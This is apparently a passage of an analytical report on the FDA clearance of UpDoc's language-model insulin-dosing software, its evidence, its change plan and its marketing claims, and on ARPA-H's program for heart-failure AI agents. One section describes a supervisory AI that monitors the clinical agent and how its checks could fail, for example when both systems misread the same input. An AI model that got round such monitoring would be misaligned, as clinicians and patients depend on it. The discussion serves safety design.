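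An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in 691 devices on the FDA's list up to 2023. The FDA had cleared 668 of them through 510(k) and 20 through De Novo. The public documents reported a randomized trial for six devices and participants' demographics for 31.

The count of 34 is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they would miss any trial that a company left out of its summary, such as the Stanford trial. Even if they had found it, they would not have counted it as patient-centered, because its main outcome depended on fasting glucose. They classify such measurements as surrogates, which stand in for the outcomes patients care about.

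They also caution that missing publications don't prove poor oversight, because the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see. They object that doctors and patients can't judge for themselves whether a device improves care.

UpDoc's lack of clinical testing is therefore typical, but 78 percent of the 1,357 devices are for radiology. If software marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a radiologist can usually look at the same scan and disagree. UpDoc gives an insulin dose to a patient at home, who is much less able to recognize a wrong answer. The usual practice for image-reading software is thus a weak argument for accepting the same evidence from UpDoc.

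### What the FDA's advisers had asked for

In November 2024, the FDA convened its Digital Health Advisory Committee to discuss what the agency should expect from generative AI devices. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) records advice that goes well beyond anything in UpDoc's public documents. The committee wanted companies to report error rates, the severity of errors and how often a model hallucinates (produces false content). It also asked whether a device gives the same result on repeated tests and how well it works in different populations.

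The committee also wanted a description of the underlying model, including its known failures and the limits on its inputs and outputs. It recommended a monitoring plan before clearance and thought it may be important for users to know they are dealing with generative AI. It acknowledged that a company using another firm's model might struggle to supply some of this. It also said the amount of evidence should depend on the risk.

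The committee only advises. UpDoc may have given reviewers some of these figures in confidence, but none are in the public record. The committee met again on 6 November 2025, while UpDoc's application was under review, but it discussed mental health devices, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

### Changes authorized in advance

The clearance also included a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a list of future changes, with tests for each, that the FDA authorizes in advance. UpDoc can make these changes without a new submission. The decision summary refers to six categories of changes but lists five, as does UpDoc's summary, so "six" is probably a drafting error.

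| Category | Examples from the decision summary |
|---|---|
| Default values and clinical definitions | Default fasting target, number of readings in an average, highest maximum dose a clinician can set, symptom definitions |
| Insulin products | Newly approved insulins, dose ranges based on updated guidelines |
| Dosing features | Carbohydrate counting, corrections before meals, sliding scales |
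| User interface | Spanish or Mandarin, dashboard layout, icons |
| Data input | Apple HealthKit, new glucose monitor connections, voice commands |

Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the "core clinical decision-making" unaltered, but a change can meet both conditions and still give a patient a different dose. Under the first category, for example, UpDoc could switch from averaging three fasting readings to averaging five. If a patient with a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL had readings of 110, 115, 120, 140 and 145 on five consecutive mornings, the last three would average 135 and the dose would go up, whereas all five would average 126 and the dose would stay the same.

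The third category is broader. A sliding scale is a table that sets the mealtime dose according to the current glucose reading, and using one is new clinical behavior for the product. UpDoc describes this category as expanding dosing options "within the cleared dosing logic". That limits the options only if the logic itself has clear limits, and UpDoc hasn't published the logic.

Before UpDoc releases a change, the software must pass automated tests that check individual functions, how the parts work together, and whether existing features still work. Experts then review the clinical and technical effects, and the company repeats human factors testing if the risk warrants it. UpDoc must also inform users through the app, the clinician portal and updated instructions.

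A 100 percent pass rule suits arithmetic, because a dosing function that gives 26 units instead of 24 is wrong. It is less informative for a language model, which could pass every test and later misread a new sentence. The rule's value depends on how many sentences the tests contain, how varied they are, and whether UpDoc runs each one more than once.

The plan is even stricter about data from alternative sources, which must match manually entered values exactly, with no unit conversion errors. A connected glucose meter can meet that standard, but software that interprets speech can't do so reliably. If the rule covers voice input, as the table's last example suggests, UpDoc may have to ask patients to confirm every value before using it.

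### If UpDoc changes its language model

UpDoc will almost certainly have to replace its language model at some point, if it hasn't already. It named its models in January 2024, nearly two years before the clearance, and suppliers retire old models. None of the five categories mentions replacing the model.

On the published wording, replacing the model probably falls outside the plan. The closest category is data input, and UpDoc could argue that a new model collects the same readings and symptoms in a different way while the dosing rules stay the same. However, that category covers additional ways of entering data, such as a link to Apple HealthKit, and a new model would change how the software interprets input from every patient who already uses voice or chat. UpDoc's summary also requires that a new input method not affect data quality, which a new model might do.

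A new model wouldn't automatically require a new 510(k). Under the rules in the clearance letter, a company must file again for a major change to the intended use or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company is the first to judge whether a change qualifies. If UpDoc decided that a new model had no significant effect, it would record its reasoning internally and keep selling the product, and doctors might never learn of the change.

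The supplier might also change the model without UpDoc's involvement. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA restated the principle that a device maker using bought-in software gives up control over the software's development but remains responsible for its safety. The agency also said it had not yet authorized any device whose AI keeps changing after release. UpDoc could avoid unexpected changes by using a fixed version of a model and testing it regularly. It may well do so, but the public documents don't describe its arrangement.

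### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026, eight months after clearing UpDoc, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices with 26 questions for the public. One of them concerns how to handle model updates from the supplier. The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington, notes that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive vision for regulating AI devices.

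The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices suggests judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of the FDA paper's high-risk examples is advice on how to adjust basal insulin, even when the software only provides information. Software that patients use directly may also rank as higher risk, because they can't check the answer as a clinician could.

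The FDA is considering both large-scale testing and clinical confirmation for the riskier products. The tests would cover errors that matter in an insulin conversation, such as missing an emergency, accepting an implausible value, converting units wrongly and misunderstanding dialects. They would evaluate the finished product, because a good score for the underlying model doesn't show how the whole device behaves.

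Clinical confirmation wouldn't always require a trial. A company could run old patient conversations through the software, or use it alongside normal care without showing anyone its answers. It could also have trained actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study. For UpDoc, the first two methods would be cheap ways to find out how often the software records the wrong glucose value from a conversation, without exposing anyone to a wrong dose.

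The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before clearance in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is a good argument for monitoring, but the first patients to use the product would bear more of the risk. This approach also works only if the company collects the data and someone outside the company can see it. UpDoc's public clearance documents contain no plan for monitoring errors in its conversations.

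## The June 2026 announcement compared with the FDA record

UpDoc announced its clearance on 25 June 2026, six months after receiving it, along with its fundraising and first hospital deployments. The release, which Cathay Innovation reposted in full, omits the clearance's date, its number, and what the FDA cleared the product to do. Insulin appears once, in an example about a patient with type 2 diabetes. A hospital executive who read only the release could reasonably have thought that the clearance was new and covered chronic disease in general.

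### One clearance or two

The missing number helps explain why Innolitics suspected on the day of the release that it might concern a newer clearance. Innolitics pointed out that manufacturers often announce a 510(k) days or weeks before it appears in the public database. The title of its article calls the device "confirmed", which is more than the text supports.

A second clearance now looks unlikely. An unofficial directory page, *Updoc, Inc*, listed one submission and one clearance for the company in May 2026. That doesn't rule out a clearance in June, but the FDA database should have shown one within weeks, and none had been found by early December. Steptoe also identifies the December clearance as the one UpDoc announced.

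### The claims one by one

The table compares the main claims with the FDA (2025) clearance letter, the company summary attached to it, and the FDA decision summary.

| Claim in the release | What the FDA documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First medical software with patient-facing language models | Voice and chat, but no mention of language models and no finding on who was first | Silent |
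| First agentic clinical AI platform | A component named UpDoc Agent, with no finding on how independently it acts | Silent |
| Care delivery in real time | Dose increases every 3 to 10 days, decreases as often as daily | Narrower |
| Adjusting medications | Insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, under a clinician's plan | Narrower |
| Facilitating lab orders | Nothing | Silent |
| Coordinating with care teams | Instructions to contact the clinician, and clinician review after repeated dose cuts | Narrower |
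| Documenting care in the health record | A dated history in UpDoc's own system, data export, and a portal that opens from within the health record | Narrower |
| Supporting doctors, not replacing them | A clinician prescribes the product and sets the plan | Supported |

"Real-time" is a fair description if it means that patients can report a reading and get instructions in the same conversation. Dose increases are slower, because even the fastest plan waits three days between them.

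The cleared software changes only the insulin dose, but Vakili's idea of clinical AI also includes starting and stopping drugs. This makes the claim about medications easy to read too broadly.

UpDoc also says the platform's abilities come from "UpDoc Clinical Intelligence", an architecture that combines clinical guidelines, the patient's history and data from the health record. The FDA documents don't mention that name or list health record data among the inputs for dosing. The company may use such data for other purposes, or it may have built the architecture around the cleared product later. The FDA cleared version 1.0, and no public document identifies the version that the hospitals use.

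### The patient in the release

In UpDoc's example, a patient's glucose has been drifting out of range. The platform detects the trend and starts adjusting the insulin within limits a physician has approved. It then triggers "the appropriate follow up test to confirm safety" and documents everything in the health record, all without an appointment.

The dose change fits the clearance. If the clinician's plan calls for more insulin at the patient's current readings, the software can tell the patient the new dose without an appointment. But it can't enroll the patient by itself, because a clinician must first prescribe UpDoc and fill in the plan.

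By the follow-up test in its example, UpDoc probably meant a laboratory test, because the release mentions "facilitating lab orders" just before it. The FDA documents don't include ordering laboratory tests, such as an HbA1c or a kidney test, either as a current function or as a change UpDoc may make later. If UpDoc meant a finger prick the next morning, the clearance covers it, since the software can tell patients to check their blood sugar.

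The documentation described in the announcement partly matches the FDA record. UpDoc keeps its own history, but writing a note into the hospital's chart is a separate function that the FDA documents don't mention.

Some accounts of the clearance blur these distinctions. Oxeon, an investor in UpDoc, lists follow-up labs and chart documentation alongside insulin dosing under the heading "What the FDA actually cleared". Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) describes an agent that can order lab tests, but later limits the clearance to insulin doses. A blog post by the law firm Hooper Lundy, *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM*, incorrectly calls the clearance an "approval".

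### Functions that may need no clearance

UpDoc may not need FDA clearance to offer lab orders and chart notes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. It exempts software for the administrative support of a health facility, such as billing and appointment scheduling, and software that only transfers, stores or displays test results. Under certain conditions, it also exempts software that serves as an electronic patient record. A program that files a note about a dose change resembles these record-keeping tools, as long as it doesn't also analyze the record to guide treatment.

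Clinical decision support, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment, has a more limited exemption. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* discusses the Act's four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, and it must work with information about a patient or general medical information. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, who must be able to review the reasons for them without relying mainly on the software.

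UpDoc's dosing function can't use this exemption because it gives recommendations directly to patients.

The FDA relaxed its interpretation of the exemption in January 2026, within weeks of clearing UpDoc. Bornstein (2026), in *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework*, reports that the agency will use "enforcement discretion" for software that gives a professional a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This means the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if the software meets the other criteria and the decision isn't time-critical. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* describes the changes as a commercial opportunity for developers. Danzis and Dworkin (2026), in *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, found the revisions more measured than some had expected. A commentator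 quoted by AuntMinnie warned that a professional may fail to catch a language model's wrong recommendation.

Whether UpDoc's follow-up test is exempt depends on how it is ordered, and UpDoc's word "triggers" could describe any of three arrangements. If the software notifies the clinician that the last HbA1c test was four months ago and the clinician places the order, it probably counts as exempt decision support. If the clinician specified the test and its date in advance, the software does little more than schedule it. But if the software selects a test from the patient's glucose pattern and sends the order without review, the decision support exemption does not apply, because no clinician considers a recommendation.

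The law allows a product to combine exempt and regulated functions. The FDA reviews the regulated functions and may examine how the exempt ones affect their safety. UpDoc can therefore sell a platform that does more than the FDA reviewed, but the phrase "FDA-cleared platform" could lead readers to assume that the agency checked all of it. In its letter, the FDA reminds the company that device labeling must be "truthful and not misleading". A press release isn't necessarily labeling, and there is no public sign that the agency has objected to this one.

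### Was UpDoc the first?

The claim about language models is plausible but hard to verify. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, March 2025) reported that the FDA had not authorized any language model as a decision support device. The paper doesn't cover the nine months before UpDoc's clearance or other kinds of medical software. The FDA doesn't yet tag devices that contain language models, so nobody can search its list for an earlier one. Still, no rival has publicly claimed an earlier clearance for software in which patients talk to a language model.

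If UpDoc's account is correct, its product is the first of its kind that the FDA has cleared, but patients could already ask a general chatbot about their insulin. Weissman and colleagues tested two popular language models and easily got both to give the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates in devices.

UpDoc's claim to be the first agentic platform depends on how "agentic" is defined. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026) compares UpDoc with LumineticsCore, an AI system that the FDA authorized through De Novo in April 2018. LumineticsCore diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a clinician interpreting the images. That is a more independent medical judgment than any in UpDoc's public record, but LumineticsCore doesn't follow patients over time or change their treatment. d-Nav has done both since 2019, though it isn't conversational. UpDoc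 is probably first if an agent has to use a language model and adjust treatment repeatedly, but d-Nav came first if an agent only has to act without approval at each step.

Other companies choose their categories just as carefully. When DreaMed's MODI was cleared in September 2026, Pennic called it the first mobile app to deliver autonomous insulin adjustments directly to people with type 2 diabetes who inject, but d-Nav's phone app had already been sending such patients new doses for more than seven years. Pennic's headline includes the qualifier "CGM-driven", meaning that MODI works from a continuous glucose monitor. The qualifier makes the claim more defensible, since UpDoc can accept data from such a monitor but doesn't require one.

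Hospitals have little reason to prefer a product for being the first of its kind, because there are no earlier products like it with a safety record to learn from.

### Money and hospitals

UpDoc reported $18 million in seed funding "to date", including earlier investments. The company called the funding oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than it sought. It named eight investors: the American Diabetes Association, Cathay Innovation, Eli Lilly, Mayo Clinic, Oxeon, Pear VC, Polaris Partners and Section 32. It did not break down the total by investor or date.

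Eli Lilly, one of these investors, makes several of the insulins on UpDoc's list, including Humulin 70/30 and two Humalog mixes. Software that raises doses that are too low will tend to increase insulin use, although the clinician chooses the insulin and sets the maximum dose. The American Diabetes Association, also an investor, publishes treatment guidelines that many American doctors follow. Neither connection is evidence against the product, but a hospital shouldn't treat the association's investment as an independent clinical endorsement. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, advises the company, according to IntuitionLabs.

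UpDoc claimed "initial deployments at four of the nation's leading health systems" but named only Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. The fourth is probably Stanford Health Care, because Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that UpDoc is deploying the system at Stanford, where both founders are on the faculty.

The announced deployments were at different stages. Amy Crawford-Faucher, who chairs primary care at Allegheny, said in the release that the network was "looking forward to introducing" the platform and referred to its "future integration" with the health record. UpDoc requires that integration, so Allegheny's patients probably weren't using the product in June. Cleveland Clinic was running or preparing a pilot. Its chief digital officer, Rohit Chandra, said that the clearance "was an important factor" in the decision to run one and reported no resistance from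 physicians, according to IntuitionLabs. Desi Kotis, the chief pharmacy executive at UCSF Health, praised clinical AI in general but did not describe any use of UpDoc.

No results from these deployments had appeared in public by early December 2026, including how many patients had used the cleared product, how their glucose changed, how often the system locked and how much time clinicians spent on it. Five months is a short time for a hospital pilot, so the lack of a published study is unsurprising. A patient count would still help readers distinguish routine use from a trial run.

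UpDoc also promised hospitals "new revenue growth", but this would depend on a hospital's contracts with insurers. Vakili told Oxeon that in fee-for-service care, where insurers pay for each visit or procedure, a physician who becomes more productive by using software in place of appointments bills less. The financial case is better under contracts that reward a clinic for keeping patients healthy, because a doctor could safely look after more people.

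The public safety data are even less informative. Device makers must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The unofficial page *K253281* shows 1,390 reports, all of malfunctions, but this total can't be used to estimate UpDoc's error rate because it covers every device with the drug dose calculator code and the FDA does not validate the reports. No report of a patient harmed by UpDoc had become public by early December, but this is weak evidence of safety because the number of users is unknown. A misheard reading that added 2 units to someone's dose might never lead to a report, because the patient and the clinic would have to notice it first.

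### A model for other developers

The law firm McGuireWoods concludes in *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* that the clearance demonstrates "a viable regulatory pathway" for medical software with patient-facing language models, though later clearances will depend on what each product does and on its safety and efficacy. The firm expects clinical AI to remain a support tool, partly because state laws restrict who may practice medicine. It advises hospitals to define which actions the software may take alone and to check whether their malpractice insurance covers those actions.

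Nixon Law Group was more enthusiastic. According to Digital Health Insights, the firm thought the clearance might offer a "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" that would need no new regulatory process. It recommended separating the language model's interface from the engine that makes clinical decisions, which seems to make validation easier.

Developers have good reason to want to copy UpDoc. Its review took 85 days, compared with a median of 142 for AI devices the FDA cleared in 2025, according to Innolitics figures cited by IntuitionLabs. It also needed no clinical trial. Yujan Shrestha of Innolitics said there was now "one data point" for the cost of getting a language model cleared. But UpDoc has not published the cost of its application, and the $18 million had to fund the whole company.

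The clearance is only a partial blueprint for other companies. Insulin titration already had a written rule, a measurement that patients take at home and a cleared calculator to serve as the predicate. A company that wants to automate a treatment without such a calculator may have to use De Novo. A company that names UpDoc as its predicate would have no public description of the language model to compare with its own and no published error rate to match. Hooper Lundy also cautions that the clearance doesn't establish a required route for all health products with language models, and that states are testing other forms of oversight.

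The federal rules may change too. The FDA took comments until 19 October on its August discussion paper, which also covers agentic systems. A developer who starts now could face different expectations by the time the application is ready.

Clearance also doesn't guarantee a lasting business. Hygieia filed for bankruptcy in 2024, according to IntuitionLabs, the year before d-Nav served as UpDoc's predicate.

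### A narrow clearance, and what may follow it

Steptoe emphasizes how little the FDA allowed the language model to do. It says UpDoc won clearance "by keeping the model away from the decisions". The firm expects later companies to give the model slightly more of the decision with each new product.

UpDoc went beyond its predicate, d-Nav, in several ways, and another company could use UpDoc as a predicate and make further changes. Reviewers can stop this progression when a change raises different questions of safety, but they have to judge when a series of modest changes has reached that point.

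Innolitics also reads the clearance narrowly, saying the FDA did not clear an "autonomous LLM physician". It expects that software would need more clinical evidence or the De Novo route if it diagnosed freely, chose treatments or rewrote its own dosing rules. Shrestha predicts that many existing products will instead add a conversational layer and go through a 510(k), as UpDoc did. Language models would then spread through medicine without formal authority over treatment.

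According to IntuitionLabs, the news outlet STAT asked in a headline whether the language model was "an interface or the decision-maker". Steptoe and Innolitics are right that the model doesn't set the dosing rule, but calling it an "interface" understates the effect a misrecorded reading can have.

All of these firms have a commercial interest in the subject. The law firms advise health and technology companies, and IntuitionLabs sells AI consulting and software. Innolitics prepares FDA applications, and its analysis ends with an advertisement that includes the line "first-mover window on agentic AI devices is still open". Both optimistic and cautious readings of the clearance can help these firms win clients, who need to believe that a route exists and that it is too difficult to follow without help. Most of the firms' descriptions of the clearance are easy to check against the FDA documents,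 but their predictions about future products deserve more caution.

### "Clinical AI" and the "AI doctor"

Vakili rejects the label "AI doctor". In a LinkedIn post quoted by Digital Health Insights, Vakili wrote that "reducing the practice of medicine to a chatbot" misunderstands what physicians do. UpDoc prefers the term "clinical AI". The release contrasts UpDoc with "AI doctors" that are "racing to market with limited scrutiny", and Andy Conrad, a partner at the investor Section 32, makes the same contrast in a quotation.

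The best argument for distinguishing UpDoc's software from a chatbot that recommends drugs to strangers is that the software follows a physician's plan, while the chatbot has none to follow. The FDA documents support this description of UpDoc's software for insulin.

The company's supporters also point to the connection with the health record. Oxeon gives the example of heart failure, where an AI without the full record has no information about a recent heart scan, the patient's kidney function or a dangerous combination of drugs. This is a sound objection to stand-alone chatbots but a weaker argument for the cleared version of UpDoc. The FDA documents don't list kidney function or other drugs among the information that patients and clinicians enter, even though failing kidneys can reduce a person's need for insulin. The connection lets the clinician open UpDoc beside the patient's record,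 but the clinician still has to spot such problems and change the plan.

UpDoc's test for clinical AI, whether the task once required a licensed clinician, is also not clear-cut. Long before UpDoc, patients adjusted their own basal insulin under written rules, sometimes with a nurse's help, so a dose change didn't always require an encounter with a physician. The FDA doesn't use "clinical AI" as a device category.

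In the release, Vakili also predicted that clinicians would deploy agents "to help complete tasks autonomously on their behalf", much as engineers deploy coding agents. An engineer can give a coding agent a goal and let it work out the steps, then test the code and discard it if it fails. The cleared product instead follows steps that the clinician chose in advance, and a patient can't remove insulin after injecting it.

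Vakili told Healthcare Innovation that the approach "works in any chronic disease setting". According to Digital Health Insights, Halle Tecco, an investor who has asthma, responded to the announcement by suggesting that an AI assistant could use biometric and environmental data to adjust asthma medication and prevent attacks. The current clearance covers only type 2 diabetes, and its change plan lets UpDoc add new insulins but no other kind of drug.

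## Toward agents that choose treatment, July to December 2026

On 9 September 2026 UpDoc announced federal funding to build an AI agent for people with heart failure. The agent would help diagnose problems, choose drugs and change doses, a much broader role than that of UpDoc's insulin product. The money comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research for the US government, through its ADVOCATE program (Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation).

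ARPA-H plans to spend $62.7 million on ADVOCATE over four years. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) reports that UpDoc can receive up to $9.2 million, about half of what it had raised from investors by June. Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA are supporting UpDoc's work. The three companies will probably supply models, cloud computing and chips, because ARPA-H excluded projects that train a large general-purpose model from scratch.

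### Why the program starts with heart failure

In heart failure, the heart can't pump enough blood for the body, and fluid often builds up in the lungs and legs. As with insulin, good drugs exist but doctors raise the doses too slowly. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, describes treatment with four classes of drug, which a clinician starts and increases over months while checking kidney function, other lab results and blood pressure. In major patient registries, only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. Nearly half of American counties have no practicing cardiologist.

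There was also a regulatory reason, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Haider Warraich, a cardiologist and former FDA official who manages ADVOCATE, wanted a high-risk, well-defined use that would clearly fall under the FDA's authority, so that ARPA-H and the FDA could set a precedent for generative AI. "The FDA cannot authorize an AI doctor," Warraich said, but it can authorize a technology that improves outcomes for patients with heart failure. By law, ARPA-H can reimburse the FDA for work that speeds up the development of health technology.

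### Three designs for the agent

ARPA-H chose three companies to build the agent that patients will talk to. Of the three, Atman Health gives the language model the least authority. According to Hodson, the model interprets medical records and talks with patients by phone and chat, while a deterministic engine makes the clinical decisions. Atman built the engine from more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria and 6,900 titration profiles. Before proposing a drug, the engine checks for reasons not to give it, and it records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. Atman's chief executive, Rahul Patel, said that encoding cardiology in rules was slower and less fashionable than training a language model, but that a language model shouldn't act autonomously on "reasoning nobody can examine".

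Tempus AI is extending Olivia, its existing health app for patients. The new version would monitor patients continuously and run a deeper clinical analysis when it detects a meaningful change. ARPA-H doesn't say in its short description whether a model or a set of rules would then choose the treatment.

UpDoc plans to separate conversation from what ARPA-H calls "clinical authority". Clinicians will build a rules system that checks every proposed action against approved protocols before the agent carries it out.

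The new design resembles UpDoc's insulin product but may differ in an important way. The insulin product's rules calculate the dose, while the new design's rules check an action proposed by another part of the system. ARPA-H doesn't specify whether that part is a language model. These rules can block a forbidden drug or an excessive dose, but if the protocol permits three changes, they will approve whichever one is proposed. The part that proposes the action would then be choosing the treatment. Atman's design is closer to UpDoc's cleared product in this respect.

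### From a dosing rule to a treatment decision

In its call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), ARPA-H describes what it wants the agents to do. The table compares that goal with UpDoc's insulin product.

| | Cleared insulin product | ADVOCATE's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | The clinician diagnoses type 2 diabetes | The agent suggests possible diagnoses |
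| Choice of drug | The clinician chooses the insulin | The agent can change prescriptions and issue new ones |
| Dose | Fixed rules apply the clinician's plan | The agent adjusts treatment as the patient's condition changes |
| Information | Glucose, injections, meals and symptoms | Also the health record, wearable devices, voice, video and images |
| Clinician approval | Not for each dose | For high-risk situations, which the health system defines |

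Clinicians will still decide which patients get the agent, and each health system will decide which tasks it may perform. Within those limits, ARPA-H wants the agent to be as independent as possible. It tells applicants in its *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that "more automation is preferred".

Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive, said the current product works differently. "I'm still diagnosing and managing the patient," Vakili told Healthcare Innovation, adding that the agent can't go beyond what the physician has authorized for that patient.

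The software would also have to draw much harder inferences than in basal insulin titration, which involves one drug, one main measurement and one target. A hypothetical heart failure patient might have gained two kilograms in three days, have a blood pressure of 96/58, and mention feeling light-headed. The weight gain suggests fluid retention, which could require more of a diuretic, a drug that increases urination. But the low blood pressure and light-headedness could mean that the patient is already taking too much of one of their medicines. A cardiologist might ask about salt, missed pills and new painkillers, and order a kidney test before changing anything.

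In UpDoc's insulin product, the software matches a symptom to an instruction in the clinician's plan, or locks if the plan has no matching instruction. A heart failure agent that locked whenever the signs conflicted would be safe but not very useful. ARPA-H wants the agent to interpret the signs using the patient's words, the medical record and measurements from home devices. If a language model does this, its mistakes could lead to the wrong drug as well as the wrong dose.

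Atman avoids some of this by using a rules engine to make the decision. But the language model still extracts many of the engine's inputs from records and conversations, and there are far more inputs than in an insulin check-in. If the model misses a kidney result, the engine could approve a drug it would otherwise have ruled out.

### Why a dose calculator would not be enough

UpDoc would be unlikely to get such an agent cleared by comparing it with d-Nav or with its own insulin product. Both calculate insulin doses for patients whose clinicians have already chosen insulin. An agent that works out why a patient is short of breath and decides which heart drug to add has a different intended use.

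The heart failure agent would raise safety questions that never arose for a dose calculator, such as how often it picks the wrong diagnosis or misses a dangerous combination of drugs. Those questions alone would make it ineligible for a 510(k) with either product as its predicate, even if UpDoc described both purposes as "medication management", the broad phrase that opens its insulin indications.

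Atman plans to use De Novo. Hodson reports that Atman will consult the FDA in the first year and aims to submit its application within 24 months. ARPA-H requires an FDA application but does not specify the route. De Novo is available only if general or special controls are enough to manage the risk. If the FDA put the agent in its highest risk class, the developer would need premarket approval. If one team succeeds with De Novo, later developers could use its product as a predicate, which could make their own authorizations considerably easier.

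### Thirty-nine months of development and trials

ARPA-H has scheduled two years of development followed by 15 months of trials in health systems. Counted from the September announcement, the program would end around December 2029.

| Month | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 6 | Patients and clinicians try early prototypes |
| 9 | Independent evaluators begin testing the agents on synthetic patients |
| 12 | ARPA-H may drop some teams |
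| 18 | Teams have met formally with the FDA; studies under an investigational device exemption begin |
| 21 | Evaluators begin comparing the agents with cardiologists, using people with real or simulated medical records |
| 24 | Teams submit applications to the FDA; ARPA-H may drop more teams |
| 24 to 39 | Health systems compare the agents with usual care in randomized trials |

An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets a company use an unauthorized device in a clinical study to collect safety and effectiveness data. Pennic reports that UpDoc will run prospective trials under an IDE to support its application. That would be a major change for the company, which did no clinical testing for its insulin clearance.

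The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the agents independently. To move on, an agent must be "non-inferior" to cardiologists in diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy, meaning it can be worse than they are by no more than a set margin. ARPA-H's list of metrics doesn't give the margin, and if it is generous, an agent could pass despite being noticeably worse than a cardiologist.

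By the end of the second year, ARPA-H requires more than 95 percent of an agent's actions to be appropriate and its serious error rate to be below 3 percent. The list doesn't define a serious error or specify whether the rate applies to actions, conversations or patients. If it applies to actions, an agent just under the limit that made ten treatment changes per patient would make at least one serious error for about one patient in four. These are only ARPA-H's thresholds for continuing to fund a team, so the FDA may demand much better performance.

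The randomized trials will provide the best evidence. Duke University will test the agents at rural sites and in five health systems that, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute, have large rural populations. Kaiser Permanente will deploy them across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics. It will also run them in "shadow mode", in which the software processes real cases but nobody acts on its recommendations. The trials will count hospitalizations, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events, which are more convincing measures than the fasting glucose readings in the Stanford insulin trial.

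But the teams must apply to the FDA before these trials begin. Health systems then have three months to start, which leaves at most a year to enroll and follow patients. An initial application would therefore have to rely on the IDE studies and the comparison with cardiologists. The FDA could wait for the randomized results, or it could authorize an agent before anyone knows whether it keeps patients out of the hospital.

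### A second agent to watch the first

ARPA-H also wants a supervisory agent, a separate AI system that monitors the clinical agent talking to patients. It would assess each proposed action for accuracy, uncertainty and risk, then allow it or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisor could stop it and put it into a safe mode. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the supervisor would be harder to build than the clinical agent.

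ARPA-H says it wants to move past having clinicians approve a model's output before it affects treatment. The clinician shortage makes this attractive, because an agent that needs a cardiologist's approval for every change saves the cardiologist little time.

Stanford University will build the supervisor. In its design, a filter looks for outliers, a set of rules screens the actions, and an auditing agent investigates the cases that need more work. This saves computing power because the auditing agent, which uses the most, doesn't have to examine everything. For each judgment, it gives a reason that a person can inspect.

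ARPA-H wants the supervisor to be more than 95 percent accurate at judging whether the clinical agent is right by the end of the second year. Suppose the clinical agent takes 1,000 actions, 30 of which are serious errors, and the supervisor correctly judges 95 percent of the errors and 95 percent of the sound actions. It would catch 28 or 29 errors and miss one or two. It would also flag about 48 of the 970 sound actions, so clinicians would have to review about 77 flagged actions, nearly two-thirds of which would be sound.

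That is a large reduction in both errors and workload, but it assumes that the supervisor catches the clinical agent's worst mistakes as reliably as its ordinary ones. If both systems use similar language models, they may misread the same ambiguous sentence in the same way. Partly for this reason, ARPA-H requires the teams to develop the two systems independently.

UpDoc has close ties to Stanford through its two founders, which makes the outside evaluation by Johns Hopkins more important. These ties don't mean that the founders are involved in the supervisor, and ARPA-H requires applicants to disclose conflicts of interest.

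### MODI and continuous glucose monitors

Software already on the market may take over more insulin decisions than UpDoc does, apparently without a language model. In late September 2026, the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes announced a 510(k) clearance for MODI, a prescription app that adjusts doses for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin. Pennic reports that clinicians don't have to set dosing parameters in advance or approve each change.

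The table compares the two products, using the FDA's documents for UpDoc and, for MODI, Pennic and a trial listing, DreaMed Diabetes' *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*.

| | UpDoc | MODI |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose data | Entered by the patient or sent by a meter or continuous monitor | Continuous monitor |
| Other inputs | Injections, meals and symptoms | Logged injections |
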